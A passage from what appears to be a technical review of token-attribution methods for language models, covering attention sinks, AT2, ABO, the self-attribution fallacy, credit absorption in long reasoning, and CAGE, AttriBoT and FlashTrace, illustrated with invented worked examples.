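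That doesn't mean the first token's attribution is 10 to 100 times too high, because the step that rescales each token's vector before a layer also shrinks gradients during the backward pass, in proportion to the vector's original size. Sinks tend to have extremely large vectors, so this step removes most of the excess. Chen and colleagues found that the gradient in the main stream of the network, which bypasses attention, usually changed little across an attention block.

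They also measured gradients of the training loss, which covers every position in a large batch of texts, whereas an attribution for "1931" uses the gradient of one token's score at the input embeddings. How sinks affect gradient scores is therefore well understood inside a layer, but there is little direct evidence on how much credit a sink receives in such an attribution. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) found that gated attention weakens the first token's value gradients as well as its attention. Gradient attributions for gated models may therefore be less distorted, though this paper also studied training rather than attribution.

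A token's credit also depends on the formula that turns gradients into scores. Scoring each token by the length of the gradient at its value vector reproduces the nine-to-one ratio of the attention head in the worked example. Multiplying the gradient by the value vector would again score the year higher than the start token, because the start token's value vector is so short. Standard gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, which may not be short.

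### How a sink distorts shares

Many tools divide each score by the total and display shares. If a sink receives much of the total, every other share shrinks, and by a different factor for each output token. The following scores are invented:

| | Explaining "1931" in S2 | Explaining "three" in S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 8 | 2 |
| "1931" in P1 | 1 | 1 |
| All other tokens | 1 | 3 |
| Share of "1931" in P1, with the start token | 10% | 17% |
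| Share of "1931" in P1, without it | 50% | 25% |

The year in P1 seems to matter more for the later word when the start token is included, but only half as much when it is excluded. Its raw score is 1 in both columns, so these apparent trends come entirely from the other tokens.

This affects comparisons between early and late parts of an answer because early positions have fewer tokens to attend to, so Ran-Milo and colleagues measured attention only from the second half of each text. Other fixed text, such as the chat-template tokens that mark each speaker's turn, can distort shares in the same way if it receives much of the credit.

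Negative scores can make shares meaningless. If the start token scores −1.8 and the other tokens total 2, the sum is 0.2, and a year with a score of 1 gets a 500% share. It is safer to compare raw scores for the same target, or shares calculated without the sink.

### Dropping the sink or weighting by value

An analyst can remove the start token from the input, or keep it there and omit it only from the explanation. Removing it from the input can ruin the model's predictions, as in the experiment by Barbero and colleagues, or move the attention sink to another token. Another of their models was trained without a fixed marker at the start. Removing the marker changed that model's loss by only 0.01, and about 65% of heads still had a sink on whichever token came first.

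It is usually better to hold the start token fixed, which for Integrated Gradients means using the real start token in the baseline too.

Holding the first token fixed is less suitable when it is an ordinary word. Without a start marker, the sink in the bridge prompt could fall on "Ines", and the explanation would lose part of the designer's name. Sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites recent evidence that the sink encodes global information that affects the output. The remedy also does not address smaller sinks, which Su and colleagues report at delimiters and words with little meaning.

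Weighting attention by the size of the value vector handles sinks wherever they occur:

$$A_j = a_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

In the example head, this gives the year 85% of the total instead of 10%. The premise is well supported. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, and Su and colleagues cite similar results for BERT, OLMo and other Llama models.

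However, a long value vector is not necessarily relevant. Vectors of the same length could make "1931" more likely, make it less likely, or affect some other word. The formula also covers only one head in one layer. By the middle layers, the vector at each position contains information from earlier positions, so a high score for the token "in" may reflect the year that an earlier layer copied there.

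### Learning which heads to trust

Heads differ in how useful their attention is for attribution. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn one coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text $i$ as

$$A_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the answer sentence, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, they blocked attention to a random half of the context, on average, and measured the probability of the original sentence. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining pieces predicted these probabilities as well as possible. With 32 such runs for each of 2,000 examples, training takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only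 once per model.

Tests of AT2 covered summaries and answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's use of its own written reasoning. AT2 consistently outperformed both gradient lengths and average attention. It did about as well as ContextCite's approach, which needs at least 32 forward passes for each answer, and took less than half the time of one forward pass. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those trained for the specific task.

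AT2 can ignore heads that attend mostly to sinks, but it can't distinguish a sink from a fact within the same head. Any positive coefficient for the head in the worked example would still favor the start token by nine to one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoided this because they scored only the supplied context and the model's reasoning, not the start token. Punctuation within the context could still cause this problem. Also multiplying the attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors might help.

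### A needle in a haystack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested how much credit goes to irrelevant text. They hid a sentence such as 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long, unrelated essay and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed attributions for "Yin". The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt (the general instructions at the start), the hidden sentence and the question. They averaged it over different positions of the hidden sentence. For Llama-2-7B, the results in percent were:

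| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Gradient length | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| TokenSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 17.7 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| AtMan (perturbs attention to a token) | 19.9 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.6 |

At 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score. Zhang and colleagues also ran prompts of 10,000 tokens on Mistral-7B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters. On both models, every existing method they tested gave more than 94% of the credit to irrelevant text.

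That figure overstates the problem, because only about 75 tokens were relevant at any length. A method that gave every token the same score would therefore put more than 99% of its credit on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. On Mistral-7B, AT2's hit ratio fell from 20.4% at 1,000 tokens to 5.6% at 10,000, but it rose from 2.8 to 7.8 times what equal scores would give. AT2 therefore became better at distinguishing relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, but the small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens added up to a larger total. Readers who look only at the highest-ranked tokens may not notice this, but it makes the shares of credit misleading.

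Zhang and colleagues report that the misplaced credit fell mainly on function words such as "the" and "of" and on punctuation at the ends of sentences. They illustrate this with AT2's scores for one 1,000-token prompt. The pattern matches the smaller sinks that Su and colleagues describe, but this doesn't prove that sinks caused the misplaced credit. The test may also miss the most common sink, the first token, because that token is part of the system prompt, which counts as relevant. Credit given to it would therefore raise the hit ratio.

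The test also assumes, probably wrongly, that the essay has no influence on the answer. The essay's tokens compete for attention with the hidden sentence and put it farther from the question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing irrelevant passages improved answers on HotpotQA, so such passages can affect what a model writes. If the essay makes "Yin" less likely, a correct attribution should give it a negative score, not zero. Deleting the essay and recording the change in the log-probability of "Yin" would measure this influence. The influence probably doesn't justify giving the essay 94% of the credit, but without that measurement, the hit ratio doesn't separate errors in the attribution from real effects of the essay.

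### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues developed their proposed remedy from a version of the test with three contradictory passwords. The model initially answered with the first. As they added a growing bias to the attention scores of the second, its probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model switched its answer.

Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) uses such biases as attributions. It gives each input token $i$ a bias $\alpha_i$, which it adds to that token's attention score in every head and layer before the softmax. It then adjusts all the biases to minimise

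$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards biases that make the target token $y$ more likely. The second term penalises high biases. In it, $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Tokens that keep a high bias despite the penalty get high scores. ABO does not use the original attention weights to compute the scores, so a sink gets no credit simply for receiving attention.

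On Llama-2-7B, ABO's hit ratio was 41.8% at 1,000 tokens and 18.8% at 4,000, roughly two to three times as high as AT2's. At 10,000 tokens it was 15.4% on both of the other models, so about 85% of the credit still went to irrelevant text. ABO also did better than AT2 when the password had several tokens, scoring 14.5% to AT2's 4.4% on Llama-2-7B at 4,000 tokens.

In another experiment, which does not depend on the assumption about irrelevant text, Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts. With 95% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly when ABO scored the tokens and 36.2% when AT2 did. With half removed, accuracy was almost the same for both methods.

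Unlike the scores of most other methods, ABO's scores show which tokens would support an output if the model attended to them more, not which tokens it relied on. If an analyst chose "1934" as the target for S2, ABO would probably highlight P2, even though the model failed to use P2 there. This could help the analyst find overlooked evidence, but it wouldn't explain how the error arose.

The absolute size of the scores is also somewhat arbitrary. Lowering every bias by the same amount leaves all the attention weights unchanged but reduces the penalty, so the final values depend partly on when the optimisation stops. Such a shift preserves the ranking but may change the shares. ABO also requires a lot of compute, taking 50 to 200 optimisation steps per target, or 1,500 to 6,000 for the 30 tokens of the bridge answer.

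Zhang and colleagues also used attention biases to correct errors. They collected 50 mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly after misreading a word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". Extra attention to the misread words corrected 45 of the 50 answers. But the researchers chose those words by hand, so the experiment does not test whether ABO's scores would have found them.

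## How much credit goes to the model's own earlier text, and what does that mean?

A start marker carries no information about the bridge, so credit for it rarely helps an analyst. The model's own earlier words can carry such information. The "1931" in S2 deserves credit for "three" in S3, but the model wrote "1931" after reading P1. How much credit P1 deserves for "three" therefore depends on whether its influence through S2 is counted.

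### Direct and total influence

The direct influence of a prompt token on an output token is its effect with the generated prefix held fixed. Total influence also includes the effect that passes through earlier generated text. To separate the two, change the year in P1 from 1931 to 1928, and suppose that the model always copies P1's year into S2. Let $F(p, s)$ be the probability of "three" when P1 contains the year $p$ and S2 the year $s$, with these invented values:

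| | S2 contains 1931 | S2 contains 1928 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 contains 1931 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| P1 contains 1928 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The total influence of P1's year then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{F(1931,1931)-F(1928,1928)}_{\text{total: } 0.97} = \underbrace{F(1931,1931)-F(1928,1931)}_{\text{direct: } 0.03} + \underbrace{F(1928,1931)-F(1928,1928)}_{\text{through S2: } 0.94}$$

P1 accounts for almost all of the probability of "three", but 97% of its influence passes through S2. An explanation that holds the answer's earlier text fixed shows only the remaining 0.03. It would probably give much more credit to P2 than to P1, because no earlier sentence of the answer contains the year of the tram. P2 gives the correct opening year, so an analyst who trusted this explanation would look for the error's cause in the wrong sentence.

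Many existing methods compute scores for each answer token, discard the scores given to earlier generated text and add up the rest. Walker and Ewetz criticise this omission. How much it loses depends on the target. If the target is the log-probability of the whole answer, leave-one-out loses nothing, because that log-probability is a sum over tokens. P1 gets its credit at the "1931" in S2, where the wrong year entered the answer. If the target is S3 alone, P1 loses that credit. Walker and Ewetz therefore pass credit from the generated text back to the prompt, which requires further assumptions.

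A prompt can have a large influence on an answer through the text the model generates first. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gave models questions with a hint about the answer, then estimated how much the hint acted directly and how much it acted through the model's written reasoning. With a hint called "Professor", the effect through the reasoning was significant for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on both datasets and for Qwen-3-32B on one, and in several cases it exceeded the direct effect. The "Metadata" hint mostly acted directly on the probability of the hinted answer, while the "Black Squares" hint generally acted more through the reasoning.

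These estimates used reasoning that contained no hint-related words. Generated text can therefore carry the influence of a prompt sentence without mentioning it.

### How direct influence fades

The prompt's direct influence tends to shrink as an answer grows. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then replaced the prompt with one requesting a rating of the poem and recomputed the probability of each token in the poem. In their fitted curve, the average change in a token's probability fell from 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth.

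Some of this fall may reflect later words being easier to predict, since the effect of merely rewording the request also declined. The rewording effect was much smaller, averaging 0.010 against 0.034 for the rating prompt. In all five models tested, the rating prompt still had the larger effect after 100 tokens, so a prompt's direct influence can last well beyond the first sentence. In Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fitted curves for the two effects levelled off at different values, which suggests that the gap would remain in a longer text.

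Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the same fading inside models by running each model on two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and comparing the internal vectors at matching positions. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt and $\alpha$ lay between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, the difference at the 1,024th token is 5% to 10% of what it was at the 16th. The difference shrank about as fast when the prompts were unrelated sentences as when they differed in one word.

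The main cause is dilution, since a prompt of fixed length gets a smaller share of the attention as the text grows. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores to cancel this dilution, $\alpha$ in the trained Pythia-160m fell to between 0.11 and 0.29.

Xiang also proved a limit. Under two conditions on the network, the difference in the last layer is at most a constant times

$$\frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

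for a prompt of $P$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers. With the text held fixed, the prompt's influence on the next token therefore vanishes eventually. The constant is so large, however, that the bound gives no information at the lengths Xiang tested. The measured rates come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and from text unrelated to the prompts. An answer that keeps returning to its prompt may lose direct influence more slowly.

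A prompt's total influence can last longer than its direct influence. Xiang let two small models continue prompts freely and trained a classifier to tell from a short stretch of output which of two prompts the model had received. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect differences in detail, wording or genre. It could still distinguish prompts in different languages, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%. With the continuation held fixed, however, the effect of the prompt's language also faded. The prompt sets the language of the first words, and each later word follows the language of the words before it. The classifier test covered only three sets of prompts per model.

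Even with the text held fixed, information from the prompt can reach a later token by two routes. The token can attend to the prompt directly, or to an earlier answer token whose internal vector already contains information from the prompt. Xiang calls the second route relay. In the fully trained Pythia-160m, relay made up about half of the late difference in most layers, but this split is approximate because the two routes partly cancelled.

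Methods that score tokens by attention can credit the answer for information relayed from the prompt. For example, a head that attends to "opened" in S2 may be retrieving the year that came from P1, in which case the method would credit S2. Perturbing P1, or taking the gradient at its embeddings, includes the influence that P1 has through S2.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen measured how much credit the prefix gets when it is eligible, using Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 questions. Ignoring signs, the average shares were:

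| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |

Much of the template's share went to the start-of-text marker, an attention sink. Excluding the template tokens raises the prefix's share to 45%.

The answers had at most 16 tokens, so the average prefix was at most 7.5 tokens long. The prefix still got more credit than the question, and a longer one would probably get a larger share. However, Nguyen explained the logit, which also gives credit to words that make every plausible candidate more likely. Contrasting two candidates might reduce the prefix's share.

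Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt did not matter because most of the credit went to the model's own earlier text. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When all earlier tokens can receive credit, the credit for "noir" concentrates on "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. When Nguyen holds those three words fixed, the credit concentrates on "black", which determines the colour.

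The fallacy can lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and most of the attribution for it falls on the summary's preceding words. An engineer might conclude that the source document played no part and change how the system picks tokens. But the scores only identify the text that helped predict the next token. To find out whether a passage in the document misled the model, the engineer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the document's tokens.

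Nguyen compared the two procedures and found that discarding the prefix's scores afterwards gives different results. On average, the procedures' top five prompt tokens overlapped by 56%, so about two of the five changed.

Holding the prefix fixed works well for the "1931" in S2, because neither S1 nor "It opened in" contains a year, but it works badly for "three", because most of P1's influence on that word passes through S2.

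If attribution is meant to show what helped predict the next token, giving recent text a large share of the credit is often correct. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest stretch of recent text a model needed to predict the next token confidently. In documents of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of predictions.

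The figure covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, so it leaves out the hardest cases. It also doesn't rule out that the model used distant text, because a recent passage can be enough on its own and still repeat something from further back. The other 20% to 25% may well include the names and dates that a reader most wants to trace to a source.

### Absorption in long reasoning

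Many models write long reasoning before their final answer, which adds far more generated text than Nguyen's short answers contained. Pan and colleagues studied the resulting absorption, in which attribution concentrates on the generated text and leaves little for the prompt that shaped it. They had Qwen-3 8B follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a long text, a task it solved both with and without reasoning first. When they explained the final answer with AttnLRP, the reasoning's share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer.

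They also measured the recovery rate, the fraction of the true evidence tokens that appear among the top 10% of prompt tokens by attribution. It was 26% when the model answered immediately and under 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so attribution no longer helped find the evidence when the model reasoned first.

The share of attribution that goes to the reasoning grows partly because there are more reasoning tokens to score. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the reasoning has 9,000, giving every token the same score would assign 90% of the total to the reasoning.

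The lower recovery rate is more informative because the ranking excludes generated tokens. If absorption had only shrunk all the prompt's scores by the same factor, their order and the recovery rate would have stayed the same, so the order must have changed. A plausible explanation is that once the reasoning contains the intermediate results, the final answer hardly depends directly on the sentences they came from. The remaining direct influence may then come from other parts of the prompt, such as the question.

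This evidence is weak because the experiment used a single example. The two results may also come from different attribution methods. The paper's main text names only AttnLRP, but according to an appendix, the baseline for the recovery figures is a perturbation method.

Pan and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 100 correctly solved problems for each of four versions of the task. After the model had reasoned, perturbation recovered 1% to 6% of the evidence, which is worse than chance, while AttnLRP recovered 17% to 23%, which is somewhat better than chance. The larger test had no condition without reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much the reasoning lowered these rates.

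In the bridge answer, a large share for S2 would also not prove that "three" is a knock-on error. Telling a knock-on error from absorption requires changing S2 and checking whether "three" changes too.

### When the answer repeats the prompt

Repetition may explain why perturbation did so badly. Reasoning often restates the evidence, and when a model has two copies of a fact, perturbing only one may barely change its output.

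Suppose the answer about the bridge had a fourth sentence that mentioned "Marlow" again. The name already appears in P1 and S1. With invented numbers, the log-probability of this later "Marlow" depends on the copies as follows:

| Copies left in place | Log-probability of "Marlow" |
|---|---|
| P1 and S1 | −0.1 |
| P1 only | −0.3 |
| S1 only | −0.2 |
| Neither | −6.1 |

Leave-one-out gives P1 a score of 0.1 and S1 a score of 0.2, but removing both copies of the name lowers the log-probability by 6.0, so the two separate scores miss 95% of the joint effect. From those scores alone, an analyst might conclude that the model knew the name from training.

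Shapley values recover it by averaging over the orders in which the copies could be added:

| Order | Gain from P1 | Gain from S1 |
|---|---|---|
| P1, then S1 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| S1, then P1 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 2.95 | 3.05 |

The averages add up to 6.0, and both copies now get substantial credit.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which three AI agents give the same perfect answer. The result is worth 14 whether one, two or all three contribute, so leave-one-out gives each agent 0. Shapley values give each agent a third of 14, or about 4.7.

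Equal division works for the next-token question, since either copy would have been enough. It works less well for the question about the prompt, because the prompt's share shrinks each time the answer repeats the name. If the copies were perfectly interchangeable, P1 would get 3.0 of the 6.0 after one repetition in the answer, but only 0.6 after nine. Shapley values therefore give credit to redundant evidence, but most of the credit can still go to the answer's own text.

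Using only the order in which the text appeared, P1 and then S1, would give P1 a credit of 5.8 and S1 a credit of 0.2. That is reasonable if the model took the name in S1 from P1, but it gives P1 too much credit if the model would have named Marlow anyway.

Averaging over combinations of prompt pieces alone doesn't help. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), for instance, defines Shapley values over the documents that a search system has added to a prompt. These values can divide credit between two documents that contain the same fact. But if the answer's own copy of the fact stays in place in every combination, the prompt's copies add little. In the example, P1 would get 0.1 again.

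Joint removal avoids the question of how to divide the credit, but the analyst has to find the right pieces to remove together. The last token of the original bridge answer has 53 tokens before it, which form 1,378 pairs and 23,426 triples. Working with whole sentences is more manageable, because the two prompt sentences and three original answer sentences have only 32 combinations. An analyst could test how each one affects the later "Marlow".

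In a long answer, an analyst could search for repeated names and numbers to narrow the choice of what to remove, then remove all copies of one fact at once. This search would miss paraphrases and cases like the hint experiment, where the reasoning carried the hint's influence without any of its words.

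## Can credit be traced back through the answer to the prompt?

Removing all copies of a fact at once works only if the analyst already knows where they are. Another approach, which doesn't require this knowledge, scores how much the earlier text contributed to each part of the answer. It then passes the credit assigned to generated text back, step by step, until it reaches the prompt.

### CAGE: credit as a chain of shares

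Walker and Ewetz call their version CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It can use the scores of any attribution method and has four steps:

1. Score every generated unit, such as a sentence, against each earlier unit of the prompt and the answer.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide the scores for each generated unit by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Multiply these shares along every path from the chosen output back to the prompt, and add up the products.

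Suppose the first three steps give these shares for the bridge answer:

| Sentence explained | P1 | P2 | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| S2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| S3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the analyst discarded the credit that S3 gives to S1 and S2, only 0.2 would remain, with 25% of it going to P1 and 75% to P2. CAGE follows the discarded credit further back. Each prompt sentence can reach S3 by four routes:

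| Route to S3 | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Through S1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Through S2 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Through S1, then S2 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.126 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014 |
| Total | 0.616 | 0.384 |

P1 now gets 61.6% of the credit and P2 gets 38.4%, which reverses the ranking. The new ranking is more useful for explaining why S3 contains "three", because the wrong year came from P1 and reached S3 mainly through S2.

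Long answers have far too many paths to list, but a matrix formula adds them all up. Let $A$ be the table of shares, with a row and a column for every unit and zeros in the rows of the prompt. The entries of $A^2$ are the credit along paths of two steps, those of $A^3$ the credit along paths of three steps, and so on. Text can depend only on earlier text, so the series ends, and its sum is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

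where $I$ is the identity matrix. The row of $Y$ for S3 contains the totals 0.616 and 0.384.

The paper also gives a formula for a single output, which takes the output's row of $A$ and adds the rows of all earlier units, weighted by their shares. When applied to the original rows, this formula misses every path of more than two steps. In the example, it gives P1 0.49 and P2 0.37, which add up to 0.86 instead of 1 because it leaves out the path through S1 and then S2. Implementations of CAGE can avoid this error by using the matrix formula or by updating the rows in order from the start of the answer.

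To explain several sentences together, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$. For S2 and S3, the sum counts P1's influence on S2 once as credit for S2 and again as part of the credit for S3. This is reasonable for measuring how the prompt shaped the answer as the model wrote it. But the sum does not predict how much the stored answer's log-probability would fall without P1, because S2 would stay in place.

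### What the shares leave out

Dividing each row by its sum hides how much a sentence depended on its context. Suppose removing P1, P2 and S1 lowers the log-probability of S2 by 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0, respectively. The shares are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Drops of only 0.025, 0.015 and 0.010 would give the same shares, although the model would have written S2 with almost the same probability without any of those sentences.

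This matters when the model draws on knowledge stored in its weights. A false opening date memorised in training has no cause in the prompt, but CAGE still passes all of S2's credit back to P1 and P2. An analyst could add an entry for stored knowledge to the table. If that entry took 60% of S2's row and the other shares shrank in proportion, S3's credit would be 33% for P1, 25% for P2 and 42% for stored knowledge. Stored knowledge's share of S2's row is hard to estimate, but the analyst can get a rough guide by removing all the earlier text and measuring how probable S2 remains.

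Setting negative scores to zero hides which inputs opposed the output. P2 contains the correct year, and it scored −4.1 in the earlier contrast between "1931" and "1934". Suppose the analyst uses that contrast to score S2, and P1 scores 2.5 and S1 scores 1.0. CAGE removes P2 from the row and divides the credit between P1 and S1. For S3, P1 then gets 82% in total and P2 gets 18%. P2 appears to have made a small positive contribution, although it was the strongest evidence against the error. This matters because an engineer would probably respond differently if the model had overridden the correct date than if it had never had it.

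Walker and Ewetz argue that both steps keep the scores stable. Negative scores can flip the sign of the product repeatedly along a path and cancel useful credit, and raw scores can grow very large when multiplied. Three links with a score of 5 each would give a path a score of 125. In one of their examples without normalisation, a generated sentence that was not the target far outweighed all the others.

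In the paper's ablation on 100 questions with Qwen3-8B, normalising perturbation scores improved the deletion score from 0.212 to 0.186 (lower is better). Normalising scores that multiply attention by Integrated Gradients made the result slightly worse, at 0.351 against 0.346. The paper nevertheless describes the benefit as consistent.

Multiplying shares also assumes that influence passes on in proportion, but it doesn't have to. P2 has a share of 0.3 in S2, perhaps because it supplied the idea of a bridge opening, while S3 may have taken only the year from S2. CAGE still gives P2 30% of the credit that passes through S2. Scoring tokens instead of sentences would separate "opened" from "1931", but it would take much more computation, and the vector at a single token can also carry several kinds of information.

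### Does CAGE find the right sentences?

To test CAGE against known evidence, Walker and Ewetz took arithmetic word problems of at least three sentences and inserted copies of the filler "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences. The model solved each problem step by step, and they computed attribution for the final sentence of its solution. Their coverage measure is the fraction of real problem sentences whose share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share.

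CAGE had better coverage than the usual approach, which discards credit for generated text, in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method. The average gain was 40%, but it varied widely by method:

| Scores used | Average gain in coverage |
|---|---|
| Gradient methods (two) | 6% |
| Context length probing | 15% |
| ReAGent | 84% |
| Sentence replacement | 90% |

Context length probing here replaces a sentence and measures the change in the whole predicted distribution. The two methods that gained the most had started with the lowest coverage. A likely reason is that the model's solution repeats numbers from the problem, and CAGE can trace credit through the repeated numbers back to the problem.

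The measure is too lenient, however. In the paper's illustrated example, real and filler sentences alternate. If a problem has four of each, a method that scores all eight equally gives each real sentence 12.5% of the credit. That is half of the 25% that counts as an equal share, which is enough for perfect coverage even though the method hasn't distinguished evidence from filler. Passing credit through many steps tends to even out the shares, so part of CAGE's gain may come from evenness. CAGE also did best on every deletion test in the paper, which is separate evidence in its favour.

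Another example shows that a graph is easy to overinterpret. The prompt contained five facts and an instruction to list three, and the model listed the second, third and fifth. For the last two sentences of that list, CAGE also credited the second fact, which the model had already listed. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of used facts to avoid repeating them. But CAGE passes credit to the second fact whenever the model's copy of it in the answer gets any credit, whatever the reason. Changing that copy and checking whether the model then lists the fact again would test their interpretation.

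### The cost of filling in the table

Most of the computation goes into the scores, and little into the matrix formula. A gradient method fills the table one row per output token, so Integrated Gradients can take over ten hours on a 5,000-token answer.

Leave-one-out fills the table one column at a time instead of one row at a time. A single run without P1 gives new log-probabilities for S1, S2 and S3. The bridge example therefore takes five runs, one with the full text and one each without P1, P2, S1 and S2. A 1,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token answer, divided into 20-token sentences, would take 300 runs, each over about 6,000 tokens.

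Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce this cost for attribution to the prompt. They combine several shortcuts:

- **Caching.** Removing a sentence changes nothing in the model's computation for the text before it, so the program stores those results and reuses them. This saves about half the computation and, apart from rounding, does not change the scores.
- **Grouping.** The program removes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few with the highest scores and tests single sentences only within those.
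- **A smaller model.** A model from the same family, with perhaps 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, rescores the large model's stored answer.
- **Pruning.** The smaller model discards the sentences with the lowest scores, and the large model rescores the rest.

For a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, grouping sentences by paragraph and keeping two paragraphs takes about as much computation as 14 full-length runs, instead of 100. Combined, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Attribution then takes a thirtieth of the time the model needs to write the answer.

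All of these except caching give up some accuracy. Grouping assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The two had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA questions, but the assumption fails when text repeats. If two paragraphs state the same fact, the program may discard both before testing any of their sentences. It also scores the remaining sentences in a shortened document, where other evidence is missing.

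Pruning with a smaller model kept 90% of the important sentences when it discarded half of the document. Liu and colleagues count a sentence as important if its exact score is an outlier, which suits answers that rest on a few passages. A smaller model may be a poor substitute when the answer is wrong, because it might not have made the same error, such as confusing the design year with the opening year. Its scores would then reflect how it processes the error rather than why the large model made it.

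### FlashTrace: one pass for a whole passage

Pan and colleagues, who documented how reasoning absorbs credit, developed FlashTrace to explain long passages quickly. It does not measure changes in the output. At each layer, it measures how much of the vector at the target position came from each earlier token. If $y$ is the target vector and $z$ is the part that one token contributed, the proximity score is

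$$\mathrm{Prox}(z, y) = \max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1)$$

where $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $y$. Take $y = (3, -1)$, with a size of 4. Removing a contribution of $(2, 0)$ leaves $(1, -1)$, with a size of 2, so the score is 2. Removing a contribution of $(-1, 0)$ would leave a larger vector, so that score is zero.

The method is fast because of the way attention works. What a head copies from token $j$ to position $i$ is $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, an attention weight times a vector that is the same for every $i$. For a whole passage $S$, the contributions therefore add up to

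$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

If three tokens of S3 attend to the "1931" in S2 with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the program multiplies that token's vector once by the sum of the weights, 0.6. It then compares the result with the sum of the target vectors. The number of slow vector calculations no longer grows with the length of the passage.

To get past absorption, FlashTrace repeats the calculation. It first explains the final answer and divides the credit between the prompt and the reasoning. Then it explains the reasoning, giving each reasoning token a weight equal to the credit it has just received. Let $w^{(k)}$ be the prompt's credit in round $k$ and $\rho_k$ the share that went to the reasoning. The final scores are

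$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0 w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1 w^{(2)} + \dots$$

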